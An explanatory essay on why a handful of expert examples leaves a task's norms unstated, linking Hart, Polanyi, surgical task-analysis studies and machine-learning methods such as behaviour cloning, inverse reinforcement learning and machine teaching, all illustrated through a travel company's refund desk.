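# What a Few Expert Examples Leave Unsaid About a Task's Norms

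## What an expert's example shows and what it leaves open

An expert teaches by demonstration when they do a task in front of a learner, or share records of doing it, and leave the learner to work out how to act next time. Parents teach manners this way, and engineers use the same method to train robots and language models, the AI systems that produce text. The learner has to infer the task's norms, the standards that separate acceptable ways of doing the task from unacceptable ones. A handful of demonstrations usually shows only some of these norms.

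The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty with two fathers taking their sons to church (*The Concept of Law*, 1961, chapter VII, "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism"). One tells his son beforehand that men and boys must take off their hats at the door. The other takes off his own hat as he enters and tells his son to look, because this is how to behave.

The second son has to work out whether his left hand would do as well as his right, whether the hat must come off slowly or smartly, whether it belongs under the seat, and whether he may put it back on once he is inside. Hart raises these questions, but there are others. The boy has not learned that the practice is for men and boys, because he cannot infer from his father's gesture whether his mother should remove her hat. He also doesn't know which buildings count. If a friend invites him to a synagogue, where men by custom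 cover their heads, copying his father would be a mistake.

Most children still get it right. Hart attributed this to common sense and some knowledge of what adults think important and what going to church is about. So the second father is relying on his son to have knowledge that the example does not contain.

Hart thought the contrast between giving an example and stating a rule much less firm than it looks, because rules also leave some cases unclear. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a motor car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or roller skates. In such cases, all anyone can do is ask whether the new case resembles the clear ones closely enough in the respects that matter, as the boy with the hat has to do. Hart called this "open texture", and scholars have argued ever since over whether he meant a feature of language or of law. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on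 Open Texture*, quotes a later letter in which Hart said he meant a feature of language (any general classifying term will meet borderline cases), though Thornton finds this hard to reconcile with Hart's earlier writing.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that even the seemingly clear cases were clear. In an example that Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in any ordinary sense, but Fuller argued that nobody can say whether the rule keeps it out without asking what the rule is for.

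Better wording also cannot settle a case that nobody has considered. The people who banned vehicles from the park had chosen quiet over cars and buses, but they had never thought about a child's electric toy car, and Hart held that their aim was to that extent unsettled. Experts likewise have not settled some of what their examples leave open, and questioning them cannot bring out a norm that does not exist yet.

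Stated rules still have the clear advantage of picking out the features that matter, which an example leaves mixed in with everything else that happened. But examples can also help clarify rules. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses how language models tend to settle on a single reading of an unclear term such as "hate speech". One remedy it proposes is to give the model a set of past decisions and ask which of them a new post most resembles, much as a common-law judge would. This can work only if the past decisions differ in the respects that matter.

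### The refund desk

Suppose a travel company wants a learner, either a new employee or a language model, to answer emails at its refund desk. It copies out five of its best agent's replies.

| The customer's email | The expert's reply |
|---|---|
| Cancels a flight because of a clash at work | Refunds the fare, less the £30 cancellation fee, to the card that paid |
| Booked a hotel for the wrong dates and cancels | Refunds the price, less the fee, to the card that paid |
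| Has broken an ankle and cannot go on a walking tour | Sends good wishes; refunds the price, less the fee, to the card that paid |
| Cancels one of two seats on a coach trip | Refunds that seat, less the fee, to the card that paid |
| Cancelled last week and asks where the money is | Confirms that the refund, less the fee, has gone to the card that paid |

All five of the refund desk's replies are correct. They also share features that don't matter, such as opening with the customer's first name and running no longer than four sentences.

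The agent follows three norms that the learner cannot see. The agent waives the fee when a customer cancels because of a bereavement, which happens in about 2% of emails. The agent never sends a refund to any account other than the one that paid, because a thief with access to a customer's mailbox would ask for that. And the agent never confirms to a third party, such as an employer or a worried husband, that someone travelled. Any of these may be a tacit rule, which the expert follows without stating and perhaps could not state. A learner could reproduce the five replies word for word and still break all three norms in its first week.

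Writing down the task's norms would help a great deal, but some cases would remain unclear. For example, a company's written norms might not settle whether the death of a former spouse or a dog counts as a bereavement, or where a refund should go if the bank has closed the account that paid. Whoever writes them may also not foresee an email from a customer's software agent asking for proof of travel on the customer's behalf.

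### Three ways for a norm to go missing

The bereavement waiver is an exception, a situation in which the usual way of doing the task is wrong. It is missing from the five emails because the situation did not come up. If one of them had been from a widow, the example would have shown the fee being waived. Instead, a learner could reasonably infer from the broken ankle that misfortune makes no difference to the fee. The company cannot demonstrate every exception, either. Hart gives the case of a promise to visit a friend, which gives way when keeping it would mean neglecting someone dangerously ill, and he thought that nobody could list such exceptions exhaustively. He still held that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," so the learner who picks up "deduct the fee" has learned a real rule, but without its exceptions.

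The agent followed the prohibition on refunds to other accounts in all five replies, so the problem here isn't rarity. But the same five replies could also result from habit, a default setting in the payment software, or customers getting what they wanted. The prohibition becomes visible only when someone asks for such a refund and the agent refuses. Without an example of that, when a customer whose card has expired politely asks for a transfer to her sister's account, the forbidden action looks like good service.

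The norm about confirming travel is also a prohibition in content, but it differs in that the agent has never thought of the action as an option. If the company asked for a list of things a newcomer must never do, the agent would probably mention other people's accounts, having refused such requests before, but would not think to mention telling a stranger where a customer spent the weekend. An expert who checks the five examples for gaps will therefore not notice this one. The philosophical paper *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* similarly distinguishes choosing not to eat an animal product, which involves considering the option and rejecting it, from the experience of some vegans, to whom eating it does not occur.

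Psychologists have some evidence that people's minds work this way. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) studied how people represent possibilities before they reflect. Participants read short stories about someone with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various solutions were possible. The 144 solutions included taking a taxi, hijacking a passing car and levitating. Half the participants had to answer within a second and a half. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips's summary in TheScienceBreaker, reports that the hurried group called immoral or irrational solutions impossible almost 40% of the time, while people with time to think rarely did. "Rarely" may be an understatement, since Harvard's news report, *Me, steal?* (2017), puts the share for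 immoral acts at a quarter with time to reflect and as many as half without it.

A variant that the researchers described on Big Think is closer to the refund agent's position. They asked participants what the person in the story could do, without giving them a list, and kept asking until each participant had given at least five answers. Participants seldom suggested immoral options, and did so only after thinking hard.

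How far this carries over to experts at work is less certain. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the basic effect, but it did not follow the special permissions of war, where soldiers may kill combatants, in the way they had predicted. That is a reason for caution about extending the effect from plain wrongs like hijacking to norms specific to one trade. But Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed work across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are the likely and generally valuable ones, in many areas besides morality. Morris and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,972 US residents and found that the few candidates that come to mind are those that succeeded in the past, even where that success has no bearing on the present case. People then deliberate only within that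 short list, which is presumably well established for an agent with ten years at the refund desk.

### What a learner can do with demonstrations

How much harm the missing norms do depends partly on how the learner uses the five replies. The learner needs a policy, which determines what to do in every situation it might meet. At the refund desk, the policy must give a reply to any email, including those nobody has written yet, but the demonstrations show replies to only five.

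The most direct way to learn from an expert's examples is to copy them, which researchers call behaviour cloning. Engineers adjust the learner until it gives the expert's action in each recorded situation, and trust it to act the same way elsewhere. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cite the early self-driving system ALVINN, which learned by mimicking human drivers because good driving is hard to define as a formal goal. The known weakness of this method is that a mistake can put the learner in a situation the expert never faced, where it has nothing to copy and makes further mistakes. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. If the learner can ask the expert about the situations its mistakes lead to, the number grows only in proportion to the length.

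Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to recover the expert's aim. A reward function is a rule that scores how good each action is in each situation. The learner infers the reward function that the expert's behaviour appears to pursue, then looks for a policy that scores well on it. A learner that has inferred the purpose of refunds can deal with an email unlike any of the five. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a learner that infers the wrong one will apply it to new emails too. For example, the aim of returning the money quickly, less the fee, fits the five replies perfectly, but it also gives a high score to a transfer to the sister's account whenever the card is slow.

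With language models, the practical decision is often whether to use the examples for fine-tuning or put them in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the usual supervised form amounts to behaviour cloning. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. Someone pastes the five emails and replies into the prompt, and the model learns the task from them.

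Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information in context and through fine-tuning. They found that in-context learning could generalise more flexibly, with some exceptions. Fine-tuned models can fail at something as simple as reversing a relation they trained on. Prompting also has limits. *Any2Act* (2026), on robots that learn from a demonstration, says that a single demonstration specifies what to do but cannot supply a skill absent from the robot's training, such as handling deformable objects. For such tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned the robots' control models. Hart's hat example suggests that one demonstration may not even specify what to do.

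Whichever method the learner uses, it fills the gaps from its prior, which is what it believes about the task before it sees any examples. The churchgoing boy's prior is his common sense, and a language model's prior comes from training. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat in-context learning as a choice among tasks the model has already learned, with the examples as evidence. In their simplest case, the example shows that 0 and 0 give 0, which fits addition, subtraction and multiplication. Repeating that example 64 times adds no evidence.

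A similar pattern appeared with ordinary text. On a sports task, a large Qwen model given examples that fitted several rules scored 27% with two examples and 20% with eight. When the examples singled out the intended rule, it scored 42% with two and 60% with eight. A smaller Qwen model gained a little from extra ambiguous examples, but it too always scored higher with examples that singled out the rule. The five refund replies are ambiguous in the same way. They fit "always deduct the fee" and "deduct the fee except after a death" equally well, and so would fifty more like them.

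When examples fit more than one rule, the model's prior determines which rule it follows. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) showed this in GPT-3 models with sets of 16 error-free examples. In one set, positive film reviews carried one label and negative restaurant reviews the other, so the label could have tracked either the sentiment or the subject. Tests on cases such as positive restaurant reviews showed that the models relied strongly on sentiment. Such preferences were hard to override. In an instruction-tuned model, an instruction to use the less obvious feature raised the share of answers that followed it from about 31% to about 55%, averaged over many such pairs of features. Those models are old, and current ones may well be easier to steer.

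A language model's prior could help or hurt at the refund desk. A model that has read a lot of customer-service writing may waive the fee for a widow even if it has never seen the agent do so. It may also disclose to a worried husband that his wife was on the flight.

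## Finding out what experts leave unsaid

The travel company could ask its best agent what the five replies leave out. The agent would probably mention some norms right away and others only after further questions, and might be unable to put a few into words.

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." Cyclists know how to keep their balance but usually can't say how they do it, and they may ride just as well with an entirely wrong idea of it. Polanyi's explanation was that cyclists rely on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and that switching attention to the movements spoils the ride. He thought recognition works in much the same way, as when a doctor identifies a disease or someone picks out a friend's face from features they could not list. An agent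 who feels that an email doesn't sound like the customer may also be relying on features they could not list.

Polanyi saw that a pupil given examples still has to work out what matters in them, like Hart's boy with the hat. A pupil who manages it has "discovered for himself something we have not been able to tell him." Polanyi still favoured learning from a master. In a passage that *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes, he wrote that an apprentice unconsciously picks up even rules "not explicitly known to the master himself." But the refund desk's learner has only five emails and can't watch at length as an apprentice does.

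### What could be stated and what resists it

Some of what experts leave unsaid can be put into words. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed their staff. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded learned by visiting or telephoning people who already had a working laser, or by taking on someone from a laboratory that had one. Even after a visit, the first attempts often failed.

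Some of these omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to show that you have done it, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

In other cases the builders did not understand their own lasers. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. Experts can also pass on norms that don't matter. One laboratory shared equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British laboratory tried to machine them that way and could not overcome the difficulties. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister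 rail, and both lasers worked. The refund agent might similarly insist on opening with the customer's first name, even if it makes no difference.

Collins's later paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), identifies five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on in person. All five could also exist at the refund desk.

| Kind of knowledge | Why the expert doesn't state it | A possible case at the refund desk |
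|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Prefers not to, or has no room | The agent won't put in writing what makes an email look fraudulent |
| Mismatched salience | Doesn't realise the learner needs telling, and the learner doesn't know to ask | Nobody raises the subject of emails from third parties |
| Ostensive | Can show it, but words don't convey it | How warmly to write to someone who is grieving |
| Unrecognised | Does it without realising that it matters | The agent always replies to the address on the booking, which happens to keep impostors out |
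| Uncognizable | Does it without knowing how | Writing a natural English sentence |

A good question can fix a mismatch in salience, and it can bring out concealed knowledge if the expert is willing to share it. People can put unrecognised knowledge into words once somebody works out that it matters. Ostensive knowledge has to be demonstrated, and Collins thought that people acquire uncognizable knowledge only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

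His own case shows how these mix. Physicists in Moscow had reported for about 20 years that vibrations in sapphire die away unusually slowly, but no Western group matched their measurements until a Russian physicist had worked alongside a team in Glasgow. The Russians had published that the thread holding the crystal needs a film of fat, but they could not put into words how much was needed, so the Glasgow team had to watch the visitor grease a thread by running it behind his ear.

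### Why practice makes steps hard to report

The usual explanation is that practice makes steps automatic. A beginner attends to each step in turn. With repetition the steps merge into larger units that run without attention, and the expert loses access to the details.

Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013) describes an experiment with 100 people who typed an average of 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy. Given a blank keyboard and 80 seconds, they could put only about 15 letters in the right place. The researchers then had 24 skilled typists learn an unfamiliar layout. Once reasonably proficient, these typists could place only 17 letters on it. They seem never to have consciously learned the positions, rather than to have forgotten them through long practice. If an agent never consciously learned some of its norms, no interview will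 help it recall them.

Not everyone accepts that experts act with less thought. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson asked 52 golfers to think aloud while they putted. The better golfers voiced more thoughts than the weaker ones, though they should have had less to report if skill were mainly automatic. Both groups voiced more thoughts on the harder putts, and they did not differ significantly in how much they said about the mechanics of the stroke.

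Golf putting on an artificial green is very different from answering emails, but the result is mildly encouraging for the company. An agent may well choose tone and phrasing automatically, but probably does think about whether a customer deserves a waiver, and could report those thoughts if somebody asked at the right moment.

### How much surgeons leave out

The best measurements of what experts omit come from surgery, because surgeons teach by talking while they operate. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons, all known in their department as outstanding teachers, as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards to go through the procedure again and add whatever they had missed. They then questioned each surgeon closely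 about the film, using an interview method called cognitive task analysis. From this they listed 26 essential steps and, separately, the decision points, such as whether the bowel was clean enough and how hard it was safe to push.

When the researchers checked the films against the lists, they found that the surgeons had explained how to do 50%, 30% and 26% of the steps and described 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision points. The scores for steps rose to 61%, 46% and 50% if saying what to do was enough, but hearing "now pass the scope through this bend" doesn't teach a junior doctor how to do it.

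The lists came from the same three surgeons, and a single analyst compiled them. A step that none of the three thought of, even under questioning, would not count as an omission, so the true share could be larger. The paper gives the number of decision points as 14 in some places and 16 in others, though the percentages fit 16 better.

A later study dealt with part of this problem by bringing in three more surgeons to help establish a standard list. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) is about cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught it on film. On average they left out 71% of the clinical knowledge (10 of 14 items), 51% of the actions (14 of 27) and 73% of the decisions (3.6 of 5). They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

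In interviews, the same three experts described 44% of the 46 steps unprompted and 66% with prompting. So a fair amount of what they had left out was not tacit in Polanyi's sense, because they could describe it when asked. They still left out about a third of the steps, which other surgeons had presumably been able to describe.

Both studies took place at the University of Southern California with only three teaching surgeons each, and the 73% for decisions is based on a list of just five decisions. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* studied ten trauma surgeons and similarly found that those who described an operation unaided missed nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* treats about 70% as typical of medical experts, which is a broad claim to base on so few people.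 The share that a refund agent would leave out may be different.

The studies also measure only what surgeons say, while a junior doctor standing beside the table can pick up actions that the surgeon never mentions. Decisions are harder to see. When a surgeon considers taking a biopsy and decides against it, the film shows only the surgeon carrying on. Similarly, the refund agent may check every email for a death in the family and for an unfamiliar bank account. None of the five emails contained either, so the replies show no trace of any such checks.

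### Cognitive task analysis, step by step

The natural remedy is to interview the experts. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) describe a full version of this method, again for cricothyrotomy, in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately so that no one's account could influence another's. They asked about the goal, the equipment, the main steps, the standard for success, and when to perform the operation and when not to. For each decision, they asked what the alternatives were and what would make the surgeon choose each one.

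The researchers wrote up each interview and sent it to the surgeon they had interviewed for correction. Then they merged the six accounts into one document and sent it to all six surgeons for further revision. Finally, they combined the decision points with the actions to make a checklist for teaching.

They tested the result on 26 medical students and junior surgeons, randomly divided into two groups. The 12 who learned from the merged material averaged 17.75 out of 19 when performing the operation on a model, while the 14 who took the usual course averaged 15.14. The groups' scores on a written test did not differ significantly.

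The groups also rated their own confidence, and they differed most on recognising when not to operate (9.0 out of 10 against 5.1), although the usual lecture had covered that topic too. Demonstrations tend to miss this kind of norm, so the result is promising, but the ratings don't measure competence. One of the interviewed surgeons taught the first group, which may explain some of its advantage, and the group sizes given for the confidence ratings don't match those of the trial.

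The method is slow. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their three surgeons, and cited research in other fields suggesting that two to five experts are enough. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends a larger exercise, which typically involves more than 15 experts and takes three to six months. Its prompts cover examples of ineffective performance and errors the experts have made or seen.

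Merging the accounts could also remove a norm that only one expert has noticed. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, found that the studies which reported their interview methods all used several experts and then worked towards consensus, through discussion or repeated rounds of review. Consensus filters out one person's quirks, but if one agent in three refuses to tell husbands where their wives have been, the other two may see this as fussiness. It would be safer to keep such a norm on the list, note who follows it, and let the company decide.

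### Questions for the refund desk

An afternoon with two or three agents and a stack of their own replies would be a good start, and the company doesn't need to spend six months on this. The agents don't have to be the top performers, who may not be the best teachers. The questions should be about particular emails where possible, because "what are your rules?" invites the kind of unprompted answer that left so much out in surgery.

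| Question | What it might bring out |
|---|---|
| When would you not deduct the fee? | The waiver after a bereavement |
| What have customers asked for that you refused? | The ban on refunds to other accounts |
| What did you check before sending this reply? | Checks that came out negative and left no trace |
| What would have to change in this email for you to answer differently? | Exceptions close to the example, such as a death instead of a broken ankle |
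| What do new colleagues get wrong? | Norms the agent notices only when someone breaks them |
| A man asks whether his wife was on Friday's flight. What do you write back? | The norm about confirming travel |

The question about the man and his wife presents the agent with a specific case of a norm they wouldn't think of if asked for a list. But somebody has to think of the case first, and the agent's close colleagues are likely to overlook it too. A newcomer, a privacy lawyer or someone from the complaints department would be a better source of awkward emails. A language model could also draft a few hundred cheaply, and the agent could skim them for any that call for an unusual reply.

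### Language models that explain experts

Another possibility is to skip the interview and have a language model infer the expert's norms from records of their work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutoring. Each record contained a short exchange with a primary-school pupil that ended in a mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert would have given. They gave 320 of these records to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking as a series of decision steps. For comparison, they used a three-step framework that an earlier team developed through cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors.

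GPT-4o then wrote replies to 122 new mistakes using each set of guidance, and scored them from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding. Replies based on the extracted steps scored about 0.25 points higher than those based on the interviews. They also scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies, so the scores may reflect polish more than expertise. Experienced tutors who rated a sample agreed fairly well with the model overall (a correlation of 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54).

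The researchers also tried the guidance on 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring. Without guidance, their replies scored 0.84 points below the experts'. The gap was 0.43 points with the interview framework and disappeared with the extracted steps. Newer Claude models broadly reproduced the findings on model-written replies, but a weaker, older one did not.

That is a real result, but the title overstates it. The gain over the interviews was mostly in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. In GPT-4o's steps, tutors begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which anyone can do, whereas the experts' framework listed encouragement as one option among many. When the researchers required GPT-4o to use three steps, as the experts' framework did, its advantage over that framework was no longer significant. So the extracted steps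 may have scored higher partly because they were easier to follow. General tips on correcting students from a college website produced replies that scored about as well overall but were less useful.

The study's findings on small sets of examples were also discouraging. When the model had only one to three conversations to learn from, its guidance gave unstable results at or below the experts' level.

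More importantly for the refund desk, the eight steps that the researchers showed to novices are all things to do, such as clarifying the concept and checking for understanding, with no exceptions or prohibitions. A model that read the five refund replies would presumably write "deduct the fee" without listing any exceptions either. It might do better with the agent's whole archive and a narrower task, such as finding every reply in which the agent departed from the usual practice and suggesting why.

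### Whether the explanation is true

When an expert or a model explains its behaviour afterwards, the explanation may be a plausible story rather than the rule that drove the behaviour. Polanyi described an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The participants came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them. An interviewer who relied on their answers would have recorded a false list of syllables to avoid.

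Experts may also repeat what they have heard. Arsal and colleagues raised this objection to earlier research in which golfers described their last putt so that a friend could copy it. The golfers might have been drawing on instructors' general advice about putting. An agent who explains why refunds go only to the original card could likewise be reciting the training manual. Arsal and colleagues prefer to have people think aloud during the task, and cite a meta-analysis which found that this does not significantly change how accurately people perform. But thinking aloud can't reveal an option that never enters the expert's mind.

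The tutoring study leaves the question open for models. Cho and colleagues measured whether the extracted steps led to good replies, not whether the tutors had followed those steps. The college's tips did about as well overall, even though whoever wrote them had never seen these tutors at work. Good results are therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes how a particular expert works.

This may matter less to the company than it seems to. The company needs norms that give the right answer to new emails, not a history of the agent's thoughts, and it can check those norms against past replies. If the agent says that only a bereavement justifies a waiver, but the archive contains one for a customer with a terminal diagnosis, the company can ask which is right. The agent may decide that the reply was a mistake or that the stated norm was too narrow. This check is especially useful if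 the company plans to train a model on the agent's reasons as well as the replies.

The archive can't help with a situation that has never come up. If no husband has ever written in, the only evidence is what the agent says about a made-up email. The agent may be considering the question for the first time, in which case the answer is a new decision rather than a tacit rule. The company should record it as a new decision and ask someone with the authority to make such decisions to confirm it.

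## Choosing who demonstrates and which examples to use

The travel company copied all five replies from its best agent without considering what they would teach a newcomer. Once interviews have revealed more of the desk's norms, the company can choose both the people and the emails more carefully.

### Whether the best agent should demonstrate

Most people who want to learn something would go to a top performer. In *Tips From the Top*, a series of studies with 8,693 adults, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) tested whether top performers give better advice. In one study, 100 people played six rounds of a game in which they had a minute to find as many words as possible in a grid of letters, then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played the same game, some with tips from one of these advisors. The tips helped, but those from the best players helped no more, on average, than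 anyone else's. A study with darts showed a similar pattern.

The people who received the best players' advice still thought it had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, two assistants who didn't know the hypotheses coded the advice for seven properties, such as how authoritative it sounded and how many things it told players not to do. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, but that number didn't correlate with how much the advice helped. A company that collects tips from several agents and keeps the most impressive list may therefore be choosing the one with the most suggestions.

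The researchers suggest that skilled performers may overlook basics they no longer think about, as the surgeons did when they taught. Skilled performers may also communicate poorly or give more tips than anyone can use at once.

The implications for the refund desk are less clear. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out that the players had little time to absorb the tips, and that the studies were about how to do something rather than what to do. A billionaire investor may be unable to teach investing but still be worth asking what to buy. Much of what the refund desk's learner needs to know is what to do, such as whether to deduct the fee and where to send the money.

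A demonstration, unlike advice, can convey skill that the expert couldn't put into words, which might give top performers an advantage. The evidence comes mostly from sport and is mixed. *Use of Observational Learning to Promote Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* reviewed 18 studies, four of which compared watching an expert with watching oneself. Two found no significant difference, one favoured the expert and one favoured watching oneself. In two other studies, on ladder climbing and breaststroke turns, pupils learned more from skilled demonstrators than from unskilled ones.

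Showing both skilled and less skilled performers may work better than showing only one kind. *Enhancing motor imagery practice using synchronous action observation* describes research in which people benefited from watching both, probably because this helped them notice and correct their own errors. But while anyone can see a swimmer struggling, a refund sent to the wrong account looks much like one sent to the right account, so a learner will copy such mistakes unless the company labels them.

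The company needs demonstrators who get refunds right, but it doesn't need to rank them beyond that. It should care more about which agents have dealt with unusual emails, because the agent who clears the most emails per hour may be getting all the simple cancellations.

### Doing a task and showing it

The same agent will also demonstrate a task differently when they know someone is trying to learn. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner cooks the chicken efficiently, while someone teaching a complete beginner might make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat.

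Ho and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model. The teacher expects the learner to use inverse reinforcement learning, and favours demonstrations that would lead the learner to the right reward function. The model takes the probability that the learner would assign to the true reward function after seeing a demonstration, and raises it to a power that reflects how selective the teacher is. The teacher's chance of picking that demonstration is proportional to the result.

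A simpler case is teaching someone what even numbers are. Random draws could produce 2, 2 and 2 just as easily as 2, 18 and 202, but a beginner who saw the first set would probably conclude that "even" means "the number 2". The five refund replies could similarly suggest too narrow a rule.

Ho and colleagues tested the model on people. In their first experiment, 59 participants moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, but participants who were showing a partner still chose routes that made their destination clearer in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others.

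The second experiment used tiles in three colours, each of which could be safe or carry a penalty when stepped on. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. They returned to earlier tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred the tiles' values more accurately from the wandering routes, even though it had no information about whether anyone was teaching.

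This suggests asking an agent to write replies for a newcomer who will see nothing else, rather than taking five from the archive. But the researchers had told their participants which colours carried a penalty, whereas a refund agent can't deliberately show a norm that doesn't come to mind. Showing also works better for learners that infer the demonstrator's aim than for learners that copy, since a learner that copied the tile routes would copy the wandering too. If an agent writes "I have checked that this is the card you paid with" to make a point, a learner that copies may put the sentence in every reply.

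### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If the company uses replies from many agents, some will contain mistakes. Researchers have developed ways to estimate how good each demonstrator is without anyone grading the work. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version that used only the record of which demonstrator took which action.

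Their algorithm gives each demonstrator a set of scores for several unnamed skills, and each situation a set of weights for how much those skills matter there. It combines the two into a number between 0 and 1, so an agent could count as an expert on hotels and a novice on flights. A demonstrator at 1 acts as an ideal policy would, one at 0 acts at random, and for anyone in between, the probability of each action is a weighted average of those two cases. The algorithm adjusts the ideal policy, the skills and the weights together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, which included simulated grids, robot control and chess endgames, with an average improvement of 7%.

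People's mistakes are rarely random, however. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that demonstrators mix the same good policy and bad policy in different proportions. Its method trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator took each action. Better demonstrators take good actions more often, so these guesses help identify the good actions. The method then alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating how good each demonstrator is. The records alone can't determine which policy is the good one, so someone has to ask an expert about at least one action. On simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as training on only the good demonstrations, even when just 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the good policy.

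These methods suit tasks with one best way of acting, such as controlling a robot. They work much less well when experts follow different norms, because both assume a single ideal policy and treat any consistent departure from it as a lack of skill.

Suppose that three agents each get ten emails from husbands asking whether their wives were on a flight. Two agents always confirm it and the third always declines. If these are the only two replies available, Beliaev and colleagues' model fits the records best with an ideal policy that always confirms. It assigns the first two agents full expertise on such emails and the third none, as if the third agent's ten refusals were random. Treating the third agent as the expert would fit the records less well, because the model would then have to treat twenty replies as random instead of ten. The company would lose the norm it most needed, because the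 only agent who follows it would look incompetent.

Pan and colleagues ask an expert a question, which could prevent this if it happened to be about one of these emails. But their method sorts all actions into only two groups, so if the careful agent also wrongly charges bereaved customers the fee, the same answer could put both habits in the good group.

The company would do better to use such estimates to find disagreements, and then ask the agents about them. With three agents, it can find the disagreements by reading the replies side by side. It should also record who wrote each reply, because under some conditions watching two experts in different circumstances reveals more about their goals than watching one could.

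### Examples that rule out rival goals

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose the smallest set of examples that leads a learner to the right answer. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) applied it to learners that infer a reward function.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. At the refund desk, these might include speed, cost and the risk of fraud. When an expert chooses action *a* over action *b*, the learner can infer that *a* leads to at least as much total reward as *b*, or **w** · (**μ**ₐ − **μ**ᵦ) ≥ 0. Here **w** lists the weights, and **μ**ₐ and **μ**ᵦ list the expected amount of each feature after *a* and *b* if the expert then acts as usual. Each inequality rules out every set of weights that would have made *b* the better choice.

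If the learner could see what the expert does in every situation, it would have all the inequalities, and the remaining weights would be exactly those under which the expert's policy is optimal. The teacher tries to narrow the weights to the same set with fewer examples. Brown and Niekum's algorithm first discards redundant inequalities. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most inequalities not yet covered, until all are covered.

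One example is a grid of six cells in which the expert prefers to avoid the grey ones. From some starting points, the expert's route shows only that grey cells are no better than white ones, so the two could still be equally good. But from the top right corner, the expert goes around a grey cell that lies in the way, and the learner can infer as much from that one route as from the whole policy.

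On 20 random grids of 81 cells each, the algorithm chose an average of about 17 single actions to show the learner, which was then wrong in 0.7% of cells. An earlier method, designed to reduce the learner's overall uncertainty, stopped after five to eight actions and left the learner wrong in 19% to 31% of cells. A small set of examples can therefore seem nearly complete and still leave out distinctions that matter.

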